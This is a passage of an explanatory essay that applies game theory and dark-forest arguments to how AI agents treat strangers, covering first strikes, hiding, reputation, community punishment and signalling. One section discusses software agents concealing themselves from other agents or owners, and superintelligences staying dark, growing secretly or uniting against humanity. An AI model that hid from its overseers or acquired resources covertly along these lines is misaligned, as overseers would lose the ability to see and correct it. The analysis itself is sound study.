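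For example, suppose there are 20 unseen hunters, each with a 5 per cent chance of seeing a strike. The strike goes unnoticed 36 per cent of the time. If each hunter and the target has a 1 per cent chance of finding an agent that hides, the agent stays hidden 81 per cent of the time, so the condition holds. If the two percentages are swapped, a strike goes unnoticed 82 per cent of the time and a hiding agent stays hidden 34 per cent of the time, so the theorem no longer rules out striking. How deadly the hunters are does not affect which choice is better, since deadlier hunters are more dangerous to strikers and hiders alike.

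*Dark Forest Theory* cites this result as a reason to add an exposure penalty to its own model, and Ou's two simulations also suggest that the risk of exposure discourages strikes. In one, civilisations reasoned with Ou's formulas, and those that were not hostile struck a median of 36 per cent of the civilisations they found. This fell to 14 per cent when each strike had a 60 per cent chance of revealing the attacker to everyone else. In the other, successful strategies spread by inheritance, and striking survived only if hostile civilisations were common, strikes nearly always worked and nobody else could see them. Ou presents both simulations only as illustrations.

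Dam's argument is weaker for AI agents. An attacker could still rationally strike if it were in a great hurry, but Dam considers this contrived, because a civilisation able to destroy others must have been patient long enough to develop that ability. An AI agent's operator, however, can give it powerful tools and a one-hour deadline on the day it is created. The agent may also have very little to lose, since the worst an unseen agent can do is destroy it, which may not matter to an agent that its operator plans to delete that night.

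Slow punishment makes this worse. In a later version of the paper, Dam notes that an unseen agent's response takes effect only after news of the strike reaches the agent and the response travels back. Signals cross a computer network in milliseconds, but a human security team may take hours to react, and by then the attacker may have finished its work and shut down.

### How numbers change the threshold

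Ou's threshold for striking can account for unseen agents by adding two probabilities. This extension is an illustration and does not come from the works above. It assumes that *n* unseen agents act independently and that the cost of striking, *K*, is negligible. Each unseen agent has probability *v* of destroying an agent that strikes. Each has probability *x* of destroying an agent that holds back, because the stranger has revealed that agent's existence to them.

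A striker has to survive the target's return strike, which it does with probability 1 − *q* + *q*², and then all the unseen agents, with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. An agent that holds back has to survive the stranger, with probability 1 − *rq*, and all the unseen agents, with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Striking therefore gives the better chance of survival when

*rq* > 1 − (1 − *q* + *q*²) × ((1 − *v*)/(1 − *x*))ⁿ

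If strikes work 80 per cent of the time, an agent should strike when its estimate of *r*, the probability that the stranger will attack, is above the following values.

| Unseen agents | *v* = 5%, *x* = 0 | *v* = 5%, *x* = 2% | *v* = *x* | *v* = 0, *x* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.20 | Strike at any *r* |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.20 | Strike at any *r* |
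| 30 | Never strike | 0.84 | 0.20 | Strike at any *r* |

In the first column, unseen agents attack only those that strike, and thirty of them are enough to make striking a mistake even if the stranger is certain to attack. In the last column, they ignore strikes and attack anyone they learn exists, so it makes sense to silence the stranger before it can tell anyone, and more so the more unseen agents there are. If the danger of being attacked for striking equals the danger of being attacked for being known, the number of unseen agents makes no difference.

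A large population therefore deters an attack only if being known as an attacker is more dangerous than being known to exist. This is close to Dam's condition, although the targets in Dam's case may not have found the hunters. The condition probably holds on a company's own network, where other agents have little reason to attack a program merely for running, but killing another program's processes may set off an alarm. It is much less likely to hold among agents that criminals run on stolen machines, where merely being noticed may get an agent removed.

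The condition also gives no reason to make contact. In one of Dam's examples, a hidden enemy watches the stranger and attacks any agent that strikes or cooperates with the stranger, because either action reveals that agent to the enemy. The best choice in that case is to leave the stranger alone.

Thirty agents may also deter much less than the table suggests. If they all depend on the same alarm, either all of them respond or none do. If that alarm has a 5 per cent chance of going off, the threshold is 0.25, only slightly above the 0.20 for an attacker with no unseen agents to fear.

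Uncertainty about the number of unseen agents also weakens deterrence, and a single sighting leaves this kind of uncertainty. With *v* at 5 per cent and *x* at zero, an agent that knows there are 15 unseen agents has a threshold of 0.76. If it thinks there are equally likely to be none or 30, the average is still 15, but the threshold falls to 0.61, because the possibility that nobody is watching helps a striker more than the possibility of a large crowd hurts it.

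### Why would an onlooker act?

So far *v* has been a fixed number. But a witness that attacks an aggressor takes a risk, so it may prefer to stay out. Dam does not settle whether it would. The theorem assumes a given probability that a witness acts, on the grounds that civilisations in Liu Cixin's novels destroy whatever threatens them.

Korhonen argues that other civilisations have a reason to act against an attacker, even if they cannot do so at once, because a civilisation that has exterminated one neighbour may do the same to them. He concedes that they too would risk retaliation, but thinks that taking this risk against a proven aggressor, whose weapons they have now seen, is different from taking it against a stranger that has done nothing.

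This gives the onlookers as a group a reason to act, but each would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose every onlooker gains *b* when the attacker is removed, whoever does it, and the one that does it loses *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, nobody acts, however many onlookers there are. If *c* is smaller, a single onlooker will act. With *n* onlookers, where *n* is at least two, each may hold back in the hope that another will step in, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all onlookers behave alike, the probability that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

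If an onlooker that acts loses half as much as it gains, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent with two onlookers and 46 per cent with ten, and approaches 50 per cent as the number grows. If an onlooker that acts always destroys the attacker, and onlookers pose no danger to a would-be attacker that holds back, the threshold for striking falls from 0.99 with two onlookers to 0.76 with ten and about 0.73 with a very large number. More onlookers therefore make deterrence slightly weaker, the opposite of the effect in the first column of the table.

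Dam reports that Navarro and Pereau (2026) found the same kind of limit in a game based on Liu's novels. The volunteers are civilisations deciding whether to destroy a discovered planet, and the probability that at least one fires stays above zero however many there are. This holds whether the target is an aggressor or an innocent party noticed by chance.

An onlooker that punishes an aggressor also risks being mistaken for one by a third party that saw only the second attack. This mistake becomes more likely as the number of unseen agents grows, so the punisher's loss *c* may rise with *n*. Whether anyone can tell punishment from aggression depends on attribution.

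AI agents may be able to report an attack instead of fighting the attacker. Reporting is much less of a burden, and if *c* is only 5 per cent of *b*, the chance that nobody acts never exceeds 5 per cent. But someone, such as a server's owner or a cloud company, has to receive the report and be able to act on it. The novels assume that no such authority exists. *Dark Forest Theory* shows that if an authority adds at least *q*² to an attacker's chance of being destroyed, waiting is better than attacking, whatever the stranger does. For strikes that work 80 per cent of the time, that is an increase of 64 percentage points.

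### Whose beliefs matter

Jebari and Asker's argument works only if both sides expect restraint from each other. If only one side does, it will hold back and the other may strike it.

Fear of witnesses requires less, because an agent's own belief is enough to restrain it. An agent that believes there are thirty unseen agents of the kind in the table's first column has no reason to strike, whatever it thinks of the stranger. But that belief does not protect it from a stranger that believes the two of them are alone.

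Two AI agents could easily draw different conclusions from meeting each other. Suppose a newcomer to a network meets an agent that has managed the same machines for a year and has a complete list of what runs on them. The newcomer may infer from the sighting that many more agents are around. The resident would not, because it already knows how many there are.

Suppose the newcomer expects ten unseen agents and therefore strikes only if *r* is above 0.62. The resident knows there are none, so its threshold is 0.20. If the newcomer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the resident has such a list and will strike because of it, *r* is at least 0.7 and the newcomer should strike too, even though it still expects ten witnesses. If it expected thirty, it would still hold back.

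Each agent also has a motive to claim that others are watching, whether or not this is true. An unsupported claim about witnesses is therefore no more reliable than an unsupported claim to be peaceful.

### Norms of agents nobody has met

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason for restraint that does not depend on anyone witnessing a particular strike. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of the universe. They could be advanced civilisations, which are more likely to exist somewhere if the universe is very large or infinite. They could also be beings running a simulation in which humanity lives, or the supernatural beings of religious tradition.

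If there is such a host, it may have norms about how newcomers should behave. Bostrom thinks humans may then have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and that humility is a better attitude than insisting on human values everywhere. If the host's norms protect strangers, such an AI would treat a weaker stranger with some care even when it could destroy the stranger without being seen.

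Beings that may never communicate might still share norms, though it is not obvious how. Perhaps only a few ways of organising a very advanced civilisation are stable, so different civilisations end up organised similarly. They might also reason alike. An agent that expects others to think as it does can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, so choosing restraint gives it some reason to expect restraint from them. This works only to the extent that they are similar, which is hard to know about agents it has never met.

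The host's members may also disagree, since Bostrom allows that they could be anything from a unified group to rivals. If some want newcomers protected and others want them removed, an AI cannot satisfy both sides or find out which is stronger. Even a united host would be little help to an agent that doesn't know what the host wants. Humility is sensible under such ignorance, but it doesn't settle how to respond to a stranger that may be about to attack.

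Enforcement is also a problem. Over interstellar distances, a violation may go unpunished for thousands of years, and some powerful civilisations may not care what happens outside their own territory, which weakens the prudential reason to obey. The moral reason is weaker too if a rule holds only because the strong can impose it, since such a rule is closer to a threat than to a shared norm.

Unlike Jebari, Asker and Korhonen, Bostrom writes about AI, but his subject is superintelligence and the cosmos. An ordinary agent on a shared server is also surrounded by powerful parties it may never meet, including the owner of the machines, the cloud provider and the courts. It has much better evidence that these parties exist than anyone has for a cosmic host, and it can look up many of their rules.

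## The case for staying hidden

An agent can also try to avoid the encounter by staying hidden. The best-known argument for doing so comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a science-fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Its hero, a sociologist called Luo Ji, reasons from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's primary need, and civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds the chain of suspicion and the chance that a weak civilisation suddenly becomes strong, and concludes that the universe resembles a dark forest where armed hunters move silently and shoot any other hunter they find.

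In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, aliens from the planet Trisolaris are about to conquer Earth. Luo Ji stops them by threatening to reveal their location to unseen civilisations, one of which would then destroy both Trisolaris and Earth.

The hunters' first rule is to hide, and their second is to destroy whatever they find. One can accept the first and reject the second. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses separate names, "Dark Forest" for hiding and "Berserker" for sending out probes to kill potential enemies in advance. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, Noah Smith (2024) finds it sensible that civilisations would hide from a few killers, as earlier science-fiction writers such as David Brin imagined. He rejects Liu's addition that killing is the rational policy for everyone. Yu et al. (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, also keep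 only the advice to hide. In passages that Dam quotes, they warn that a hunter who shoots a child may bring stronger hunters looking for the shooter.

Unseen agents can strengthen the case for hiding while weakening the case for striking. Any that attack whatever they detect make hiding more valuable, and any that would respond to a strike make striking riskier.

### When hiding pays

Ou gives an exact condition in *Dark Forest Theory*. An agent does better to hide when

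(rise in the chance of detection from revealing itself) × (rise in the risk of death once detected) × *M* > gains from contact + cost of hiding

where *M* is again the loss from being destroyed.

Suppose others have a 10 per cent chance of detecting an agent that hides and a 30 per cent chance of detecting one that announces itself. Suppose also that one agent in ten is hostile and that strikes work 70 per cent of the time. Detection then adds 7 percentage points to the risk of death. If *M* is 1,000, announcing itself adds 0.2 × 0.07 × 1,000 = 14 to the agent's expected loss. It should hide if the gains from contact and the burden of hiding add up to less than 14.

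The 7 per cent risk is a minimum because it includes only strikes by hostile agents. If frightened ordinary agents all strike too, the risk is 70 per cent and the limit rises from 14 to 140.

The case for hiding needs weaker assumptions than the case for striking. It requires that some agents are hostile and that silence makes an agent harder to find, but it doesn't depend on whether strikes usually succeed or whether fear spreads. A large enough *M* always makes hiding the better choice, which isn't true of striking. Liu's first axiom, read strictly, puts survival above every possible gain, so no contact could be worth the risk.

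Ou also proves that if hiding is better among some number of agents, it is better among any larger number. If detection alerts ten agents, each an independent danger of the kind just described, the risk of death is 52 per cent and the limit is 103. With fifty agents, the risk is 97 per cent and the limit is 195.

That proof holds the gains from contact fixed, which seems wrong when there are many possible partners. The risk of death cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the limit in this example cannot exceed 200, but the gains can keep growing. Suppose each agent adds 5 to the value of contact and hiding itself carries no penalty. With ten agents, contact is worth 50 and the agent should still hide, but with fifty, contact is worth 250 and the agent should reveal itself. A larger population therefore favours hiding only if the danger grows faster than the gains.

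Dam, Navarro and Pereau reach a stronger conclusion in one of their games, where hiding is better whatever the other side does. But that game assumes that a civilisation invites destruction by revealing its position.

### Ou's two simulations

Ou tested these ideas in two simulated universes, running each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps. In the first, a hundred civilisations sit at random points, and each inherits whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes what it detects. In the standard setting, 10 per cent are hostile and always strike, and strikes work 70 per cent of the time. Offspring of the survivors replace the dead, and survivors with more peaceful contacts leave more offspring, so broadcasting has a reward as well as a risk.

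Broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilisations to at most 5 per cent in every run. Striking fell to at most 2 per cent of non-hostile civilisations, because most targets had not noticed their attacker and posed little danger to it. But when there were no hostile civilisations and the reward for contact was large enough, most civilisations kept broadcasting.

In the second simulation, civilisations use Ou's formulas to choose what to do, and they learn from what they see. They appear at random times and places, start small and grow. Occasionally one becomes five times as capable in a single step. Newcomers believe that almost nobody strikes, so they broadcast. Most of the civilisations that lasted 100 steps had seen strikes and gone quiet. When Ou prevented them from learning, all of them kept broadcasting.

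These civilisations did strike, and whom they struck depended on relative size. The non-hostile ones struck 68 per cent of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, 60 per cent of those two to five times smaller, 1 per cent of their peers and none that were larger. Removing growth made a very large difference, while removing the hostile civilisations made almost none.

| Median result | Civilisations grow | All equal, no growth |
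|---|---|---|
| Established civilisations that broadcast | 10% | 1% |
| Discoveries that end in a first strike by a non-hostile civilisation | 36% | None |
| Newcomers that survive 100 steps | 13% | 87% |
| Civilisations alive at one time | About 20 | About 160 |

The peaceful universe was quieter than the other, so an agent on a silent network can't tell from the silence whether its neighbours are killing each other.

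These are one researcher's models and not evidence about the world. Some of the settings Ou chose strongly affect the results. The strong attack the weak so often because a civilisation loses only 0.05 per cent as much by launching a strike as it would by dying. At 5 per cent, first strikes fall to about 1 per cent of discoveries. Both simulations also leave out alliances.

### Is the forest dark?

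Smith first objects that civilisations may be unable to hide. Space is mostly transparent, and a civilisation advanced enough to threaten others across it could build very large telescopes or send probes. He rules out seeing one-centimetre details on a planet ten light years away, which he estimates would take an instrument the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures and energetic machines would be much easier to spot. If the strongest civilisations wanted to destroy everyone else, they could check every star, and the survival of noisy, low-tech humans suggests they are not doing so.

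This objection reduces the first term in Ou's condition. If announcing itself raises an agent's chance of detection by 1 percentage point instead of 20, the limit in the earlier example falls from 14 to 0.7, and quite modest gains justify contact. Hiding may also require large sacrifices. Smith points out that a hidden civilisation would have to give up megastructures and powerful spaceships. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dark forest theories* adds that humanity is not even trying to hide, and will probably one day build something visible from very far away.

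Smith also asks who would do the killing if everyone is hiding. This is a good objection to Liu's second rule, because a civilisation that attacks whatever it finds may give itself away. It is a much weaker objection to the first rule, because hiding makes sense if a small minority is hostile and willing to risk exposure, as in Ou's first simulation.

An agent may also go quiet too late. Dam describes one that a strong enemy has already found. The enemy has a single attack, which works 99 per cent of the time, and will use it on the agent if the agent does nothing. If the agent reveals itself by striking a harmless neighbour, a weak enemy notices and attacks it first, with a 10 per cent chance of success. The strong enemy is then slightly less likely to find the agent alive, so it attacks someone else. Over seven steps, the agent is alive at the start of 4.87 steps on average if it reveals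 itself, and 1.97 if it stays quiet. An offer to collaborate could have the same effect. The example works only if the strong enemy values its other target slightly less than the agent, but it shows that hiding can be the riskier choice.

### The price of silence

If every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody hears anything, even if most would welcome contact. De Vladar (2012) models this problem in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*. Each civilisation either only listens or also broadcasts. Some want to talk, and others would exploit anyone they hear. Nobody knows how common each kind is or how many are broadcasting, and De Vladar treats every possible proportion as equally likely.

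He concludes that a civilisation should broadcast to a fraction of stars of roughly

2(*c* + 1)/*e*

where *c* is the cost of broadcasting, *e* is the loss from exploitation, and the unit is the net gain from picking up somebody else's signal. With *c* + 1 worth between 100 million and a billion euros and *e* worth about ten trillion, the answer is between one star in 100,000 and one in 10,000. For a survey of a million stars, that means 10 to 100 messages, or only a couple after a correction for stars where nobody lives.

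So occasional contact might be worth the risk even if some listeners are hostile. Strangely, though, the rule is never to broadcast if the reward for two-way contact rises above a sixth of *e*. De Vladar explains that high rewards make broadcasting less urgent, because fewer messages bring in the same profit.

The oddity arises because de Vladar calculated the broadcasting frequency that gives a civilisation the same average result whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, which makes it a kind of hedge. On his own figures, broadcasting has a better average payoff than listening only if the reward for two-way contact is more than about half of the loss *e*, or about five trillion euros for a loss of ten trillion. Above that threshold, the civilisation should always broadcast. A civilisation that wants the best average result therefore has no reason to broadcast occasionally, and de Vladar's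 calculation is weaker support for contact than it seems.

In his model, silence can be a collective mistake, because two civilisations that both want to talk may each keep listening rather than accept the drawbacks of speaking first. But the model covers only a single exchange, so it leaves out what a civilisation could learn from a reply.

### Can software hide?

AI agents are often used for the gains from contact. An agent that buys computing time or negotiates a delivery has to deal with strangers. A recent backup also keeps *M* small. If *M* is 10 instead of 1,000, the limit in the earlier example drops from 14 to 0.14, and almost any useful exchange is worth more than that.

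Agents also leave traces. Dam argues that anything able to act has to store what it knows somewhere, and storage takes up physical space that others can in principle detect. A software agent's storage usually belongs to somebody else. The owner of a server can list its running processes, read its network logs and check the electricity bill, so an agent gains little by hiding from the owner. Another agent on the same network may have no access to those records, so hiding from it can work very well.

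Secrecy can be dangerous on such a machine. Ou's condition assumes that detection carries the same risk however it happens, but an administrator who finds an agent concealing itself will probably treat it as malicious. Suppose an agent that announces itself has a 90 per cent chance of being noticed and, if noticed, a 2 per cent chance of being removed. Its risk of removal is 1.8 per cent. If a hidden agent has only a 30 per cent chance of being noticed but a 50 per cent chance of being removed once noticed, its risk is 15 per cent. Openness is then safer even if contact brings no gains.

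The choice between hiding and making contact is also less stark for an agent than for a civilisation whose radio signal shows where it came from. An agent can publish an address for messages without disclosing where its copies run, and so gain some of the benefits of contact without becoming much easier to attack. A partner may still trace the connection or pass the address on. The original case for hiding is much stronger for agents running on stolen machines with no honest owner watching.

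The dark forest idea also appears in writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the threat from an extraterrestrial AI in a dark forest universe. Albert Wenger, who writes the blog Continuations, applies the idea to several superintelligences on Earth in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025) and argues against concentrating the technology in a single national project. He reasons that a superintelligence that tried to dominate would expect the others to attack it, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation. Even one with goals hostile to humans might therefore stay dark, by which Wenger means gathering only enough resources to pursue its aims without attracting attention.

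This restrains a superintelligence only if others can see its growth before that growth becomes decisive. One that could gather resources secretly would have no reason to stop at a modest level, and the others' efforts to hide would make it harder to judge who was ahead. Staying small may also be unsafe. In Ou's second simulation, larger civilisations were easier to find, but the victims were usually small. An AI that expected the same pattern might try to grow quickly and in secret.

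Wenger concedes that several superintelligences might unite against humanity. If they could hide from each other, people would probably have little chance of anticipating this.

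## The case for cooperation through reputation and verification

An agent that neither attacks an unknown agent nor hides from it has to deal with it, and needs some reason to expect fair treatment. One reason is that the two may meet again.

Suppose two agents trade computing time. Each earns 3 from an honest exchange. An agent that takes the other's time and gives nothing back earns 5 and leaves its partner with 0, and if both cheat, each earns 1. If they trade only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both cheat. If they keep trading every hour, it may be an equilibrium for each to deal honestly until the other cheats and then cheat forever.

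Let *g* be the gain from cheating an honest partner, *w* the payoff from cooperation and *p* the payoff from conflict (here a payoff and not a probability). Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Honesty brings *w* in every round, which adds up to *w*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *g* once and *p* in every later round, which adds up to *g* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

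δ ≥ (*g* − *w*)/(*g* − *p*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. For an agent that cares equally about all rounds, δ is the probability that there will be another one, so it needs at least an even chance of trading with the same partner again. An agent whose operator will delete it after this exchange has a δ of zero and cheats. If both agents know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, which removes the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first. A known last round doesn't cause this problem in the stag hunt, because restraint is the best reply to restraint even in that round.

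The formula assumes that a victim can retaliate. Suppose that cheating disables the partner 80 per cent of the time, and that the cheater can then earn 2 a round alone. The cheater's average payoff in later rounds is 1.8 instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 0.625. If cheating always disabled the partner and the cheater could earn 3 a round alone, the threshold would be 1, and even a very patient agent would cheat. Repeated interaction therefore gives little protection against a partner that can disable its victim, unless someone else punishes it.

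### Punishment by strangers

On a large network, two agents may never meet twice. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that cooperation can survive even then, because an agent that cheats one member of a community can expect other members to cheat it later. This works without names or records. Agents are paired at random in each round, and each knows only what has happened in its own dealings. They all start out honest, but an agent that meets a cheat starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the agent that began it. If that agent is patient enough, the later losses outweigh the first gain.

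*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) derives a formula for how patient players must be to sustain cooperation. For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, it gives the following thresholds.

| Agents in the community | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the single pair above) | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | About 3 |
| 10 | 0.79 | About 5 |
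| 100 | 0.89 | About 9 |

The threshold rises slowly as the community grows because the number of cheats can nearly double in each round. An agent that expects to make hundreds of deals would easily meet it, even in a big community. If every agent could see every deal, punishment would begin everywhere at once and the threshold would return to 0.5, whatever the community's size.

Persuading victims to pass the punishment on is harder. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that an agent cheated in the first round knows hardly anyone else is cheating yet. By staying honest with its next partner, it can slow the spread of cheating and keep benefiting from everyone else's honesty. If victims reason this way, the threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent.

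Kandori's answer requires that an agent lose a lot by being honest with a cheat. Camera and Gioffré calculate that, in a community of *N* agents, victims will always pass the punishment on if being honest with a cheat leaves an agent at least (*N* − 2)(*w* − *p*) worse off than cheating too. With the payoffs above, the required loss is 4 in a community of four and 196 in a community of a hundred, but the actual loss in the trading example is only 1. A smaller loss may be enough for impatient agents, but Pei describes the required loss as implausibly large in big populations.

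Ellison (1994) solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. As Pei describes it, all the agents see the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, they all forgive past cheating and start again. A victim then has less reason to protect the community by staying honest, since an amnesty may soon restore cooperation. The amnesties must be just rare enough that an agent gains nothing by being the first to cheat. Once others are cheating, one more act of cheating makes less difference, so victims are willing to punish. This works for a community of any size if its members are patient enough.

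The agents can do without the random number by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and punishing a defection only within the game where it occurred. Each game's next round is then ten rounds away, which weakens the punishment much as an amnesty does.

Amnesties also let a community recover from accidental cheating and keep cooperating, if such mistakes are rare and independent of each other. Without amnesties, a single such mistake eventually ruins cooperation for everyone.

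These results show only that cooperation among strangers is possible. Every agent has to follow the same rule and expect the others to follow it, which is a lot to assume about agents of unknown origin. In at least one laboratory experiment, a cooperative norm emerged among people in fixed pairs but not among people matched at random.

Contagion also requires a victim that can still act. If a strike permanently disables its target and no other agent sees it, nobody is left to start the punishment. Contagion therefore protects agents better against theft and broken promises than against destruction. A victim that restores itself from a backup could still start the contagion, however.

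When agents buy and sell, a buyer cheated by one seller may gain nothing by refusing to deal with the next, so it has no reason to spread the punishment. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, found a solution that begins with a long "trust-building" phase, in which one side stays honest although it could profit from cheating. In Pei's account, cheated buyers wait until this phase ends to punish. By then each expects that many others know about the cheating, so staying quiet would achieve little.

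### Agents that always cheat

Ellison warned that contagion would not support cooperation if even one player always cheated, because that player would set off the punishment whatever anyone else did. A network open to strangers very likely includes such an agent.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) showed in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that the problem goes well beyond contagion. If about 100 of 1,000 agents always cheat and nobody knows the exact number, one more constant cheater is too small a change for the rest of the community to react to much. An ordinary agent that decides to cheat all the time therefore escapes almost all extra punishment and earns more than an honest agent in every round. Honest behaviour can be stable only if constant cheating is not much more profitable, which is true only when ordinary agents already cheat nearly all the time.

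The result limits how often ordinary agents can cooperate in any equilibrium, however patient they are. With the payoffs from the trading example, and an independent 10 per cent chance that each agent is a permanent cheat, the limit is 77 per cent of rounds among 100 agents, 25 per cent among 1,000 and 8 per cent among 10,000.

This is strong evidence against relying on anonymous punishment in large populations, with two exceptions. First, with these payoffs, the limit rules nothing out if a community contains only about one permanent cheat on average. Second, the theorem applies only when a cheat earns more than an honest agent whatever everyone else does. That isn't true in the stag hunt, where an agent that strikes peaceful strangers earns 3 and agents that leave each other alone earn 4. Peace there can survive a hostile share of up to one third in a population of any size. A few bad agents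 therefore do much more damage where cheating is profitable than where agents attack only from fear.

### New names for old cheats

With names and records, a community can punish the guilty without punishing everyone. Kandori's second main result is that patient agents can sustain any outcome that benefits all of them if each agent carries a label that the community updates by a fixed rule according to the agent's behavior.

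However, in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky found that when some members never contribute, a large population cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good, even if it can identify its members and reward particular ones. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. Policing a network is plausibly a public good, since every agent is safer when another agent removes an attacker.

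A software agent can also discard its label and return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in internet communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Cooperation is still possible, but since any newcomer may be a returning cheat, all newcomers have to accept bad treatment from established members for a while.

The trading example shows roughly how long the dues period has to be. Suppose newcomers earn 1 a round instead of 3 during that period. An established agent that cheats gains 2 at once, then returns under a new name and loses 2 in each round of dues. If δ is 0.9, two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. If δ is 0.6, it takes three. At 0.5 the dues would have to last forever, because that is the lowest δ at which permanent punishment deters cheating.

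Honest newcomers bear the same dues. Two bad deals matter little to an agent that makes a hundred, but an agent created to make three would earn 5 instead of 9. Many AI agents exist for a single task, so dues could affect most of the deals they ever make. It would make more sense for the operator to bear the dues once and share its reputation with its agents, if others can check which agents belong to it.

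Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation than one with dues, although it would be better if newcomers could be trusted from the start. Their proof covers large populations whose members have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If nobody ever made a mistake, the community could deter cheats without dues by threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence.

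### Starting small

An agent can also limit how much it risks while it finds out what a stranger is like. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model by Andrew Kydd in which two players play the stag hunt twice. Restraint in the first round can be worthwhile even when the stranger is probably hostile, because what the agent learns helps it choose correctly in the second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to what Joel Watson called "starting small" in 1999.

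With the payoffs of the basic stag hunt, an agent should hold back only if no more than a third of the agents it might face are hostile. Adding a second round raises that limit to 60 per cent, if both sides hold back in the second round only after both did so in the first. If the first round is worth only a tenth as much as the second, the limit is 91 per cent, so even a very suspicious agent can risk a low-stakes test.

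These figures assume that hostile agents always strike, but a clever one would pass the low-stakes test and strike when the stakes were higher. In the trading example, if each deal is *r* times as large as the one before, an agent's effective weight on the next round is δ × *r*, and it cheats immediately only if this is below 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.1, perhaps because a thief is about to shut it down, would cheat on the first small deal unless the deals grew more than fivefold each time. An agent with a δ of 0.4 would wait if they grew by more than a quarter. Small, slowly growing deals are therefore good at exposing impatient agents but much worse at exposing patient ones.

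The method also requires the first encounter to be low-stakes. An agent can start by giving a stranger access to one unimportant file, but a stranger that already has credentials for the whole system can do as much damage in the first encounter as in any later one.

### When restraint looks like an attack

Agents can learn from behaviour only if they can tell what it was. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a repeated stag hunt in which players take turns moving first. The second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for a strike, but never the reverse. Players care only about the current round but remember what they have seen, and a hostile player stays hostile.

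Suppose 10 per cent of agents are hostile and the second mover misreads restraint 5 per cent of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first mover will hold back as long as it thinks its partner is less than about 47 per cent likely to be hostile.

Two peaceful agents, A and B, can end up fighting forever because of one mistake. A moves first and holds back, but B thinks A has attacked. B's estimate of the probability that A is hostile jumps from 10 to 69 per cent, so B strikes in the next round. A doesn't know about B's mistake, but it allows for the possibility that one of them misread something, so its estimate that B is hostile rises only to 53 per cent. That is still enough to make A strike. From then on both strike in every round, and neither can learn anything more about the other, because peaceful and hostile agents now behave alike.

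If both players can see how each move was read, A knows when B is reacting to a mistake and keeps showing restraint until B reads it correctly. Two peaceful players are then certain to reach lasting peace eventually. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mistakes cause permanent conflict only when the other side can't see them.

Software agents could use this fairly easily by sending each other a receipt stating what they think just happened, or by writing to a shared log. But in the model the record of each reading is always true, whereas a hostile agent could send a false receipt and use an invented mistake to excuse a deliberate attack.

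Forgetting can also help restore cooperation. In another version of the model, each player remembers only the last move it saw, so a player that sees a strike can't tell how the conflict began. The longer the two have interacted, the more chances there have been for an accident to start a fight, and the less a player can infer from the fight about the other side's character. Eventually the player moving first tries restraint again. With the numbers above, this happens every third round, so conflict comes and goes in cycles.

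Making misreadings rarer reduces conflict but does not end it, because a strike becomes more convincing evidence of hostility and the players take longer to try peace again. They try again every three rounds when the chance of misreading is 5 per cent, every 12 rounds at 1 per cent, and every 118 rounds at 0.1 per cent. The share of rounds in which two peaceful players fight falls from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent and then hardly changes.

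An agent that loses its memory between sessions is like these forgetful players, and its operator might want to give it a full history. That would let it recognise a truly hostile partner, but it could also make a quarrel permanent unless the history included how the other side had interpreted each move.

### What strangers can prove

An agent that cannot wait for a reputation to form can try to prove its intentions at the start by doing something a hostile agent would not do.

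The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of such signals in the 1970s, in a study of why education might impress employers. A signal separates peaceful agents from hostile ones if two conditions hold:

- the signal costs a peaceful agent no more than it gains from being trusted;
- the signal costs a hostile agent at least as much as it gains from being trusted.

A signal of honesty has to burden agents that intend to attack more than it burdens honest ones. In the trading example, trust raises an honest agent's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and a cheat's from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. If the signal simply requires both to waste the same amount of resources, any amount that is worthwhile for an honest agent is also worthwhile for a cheat.

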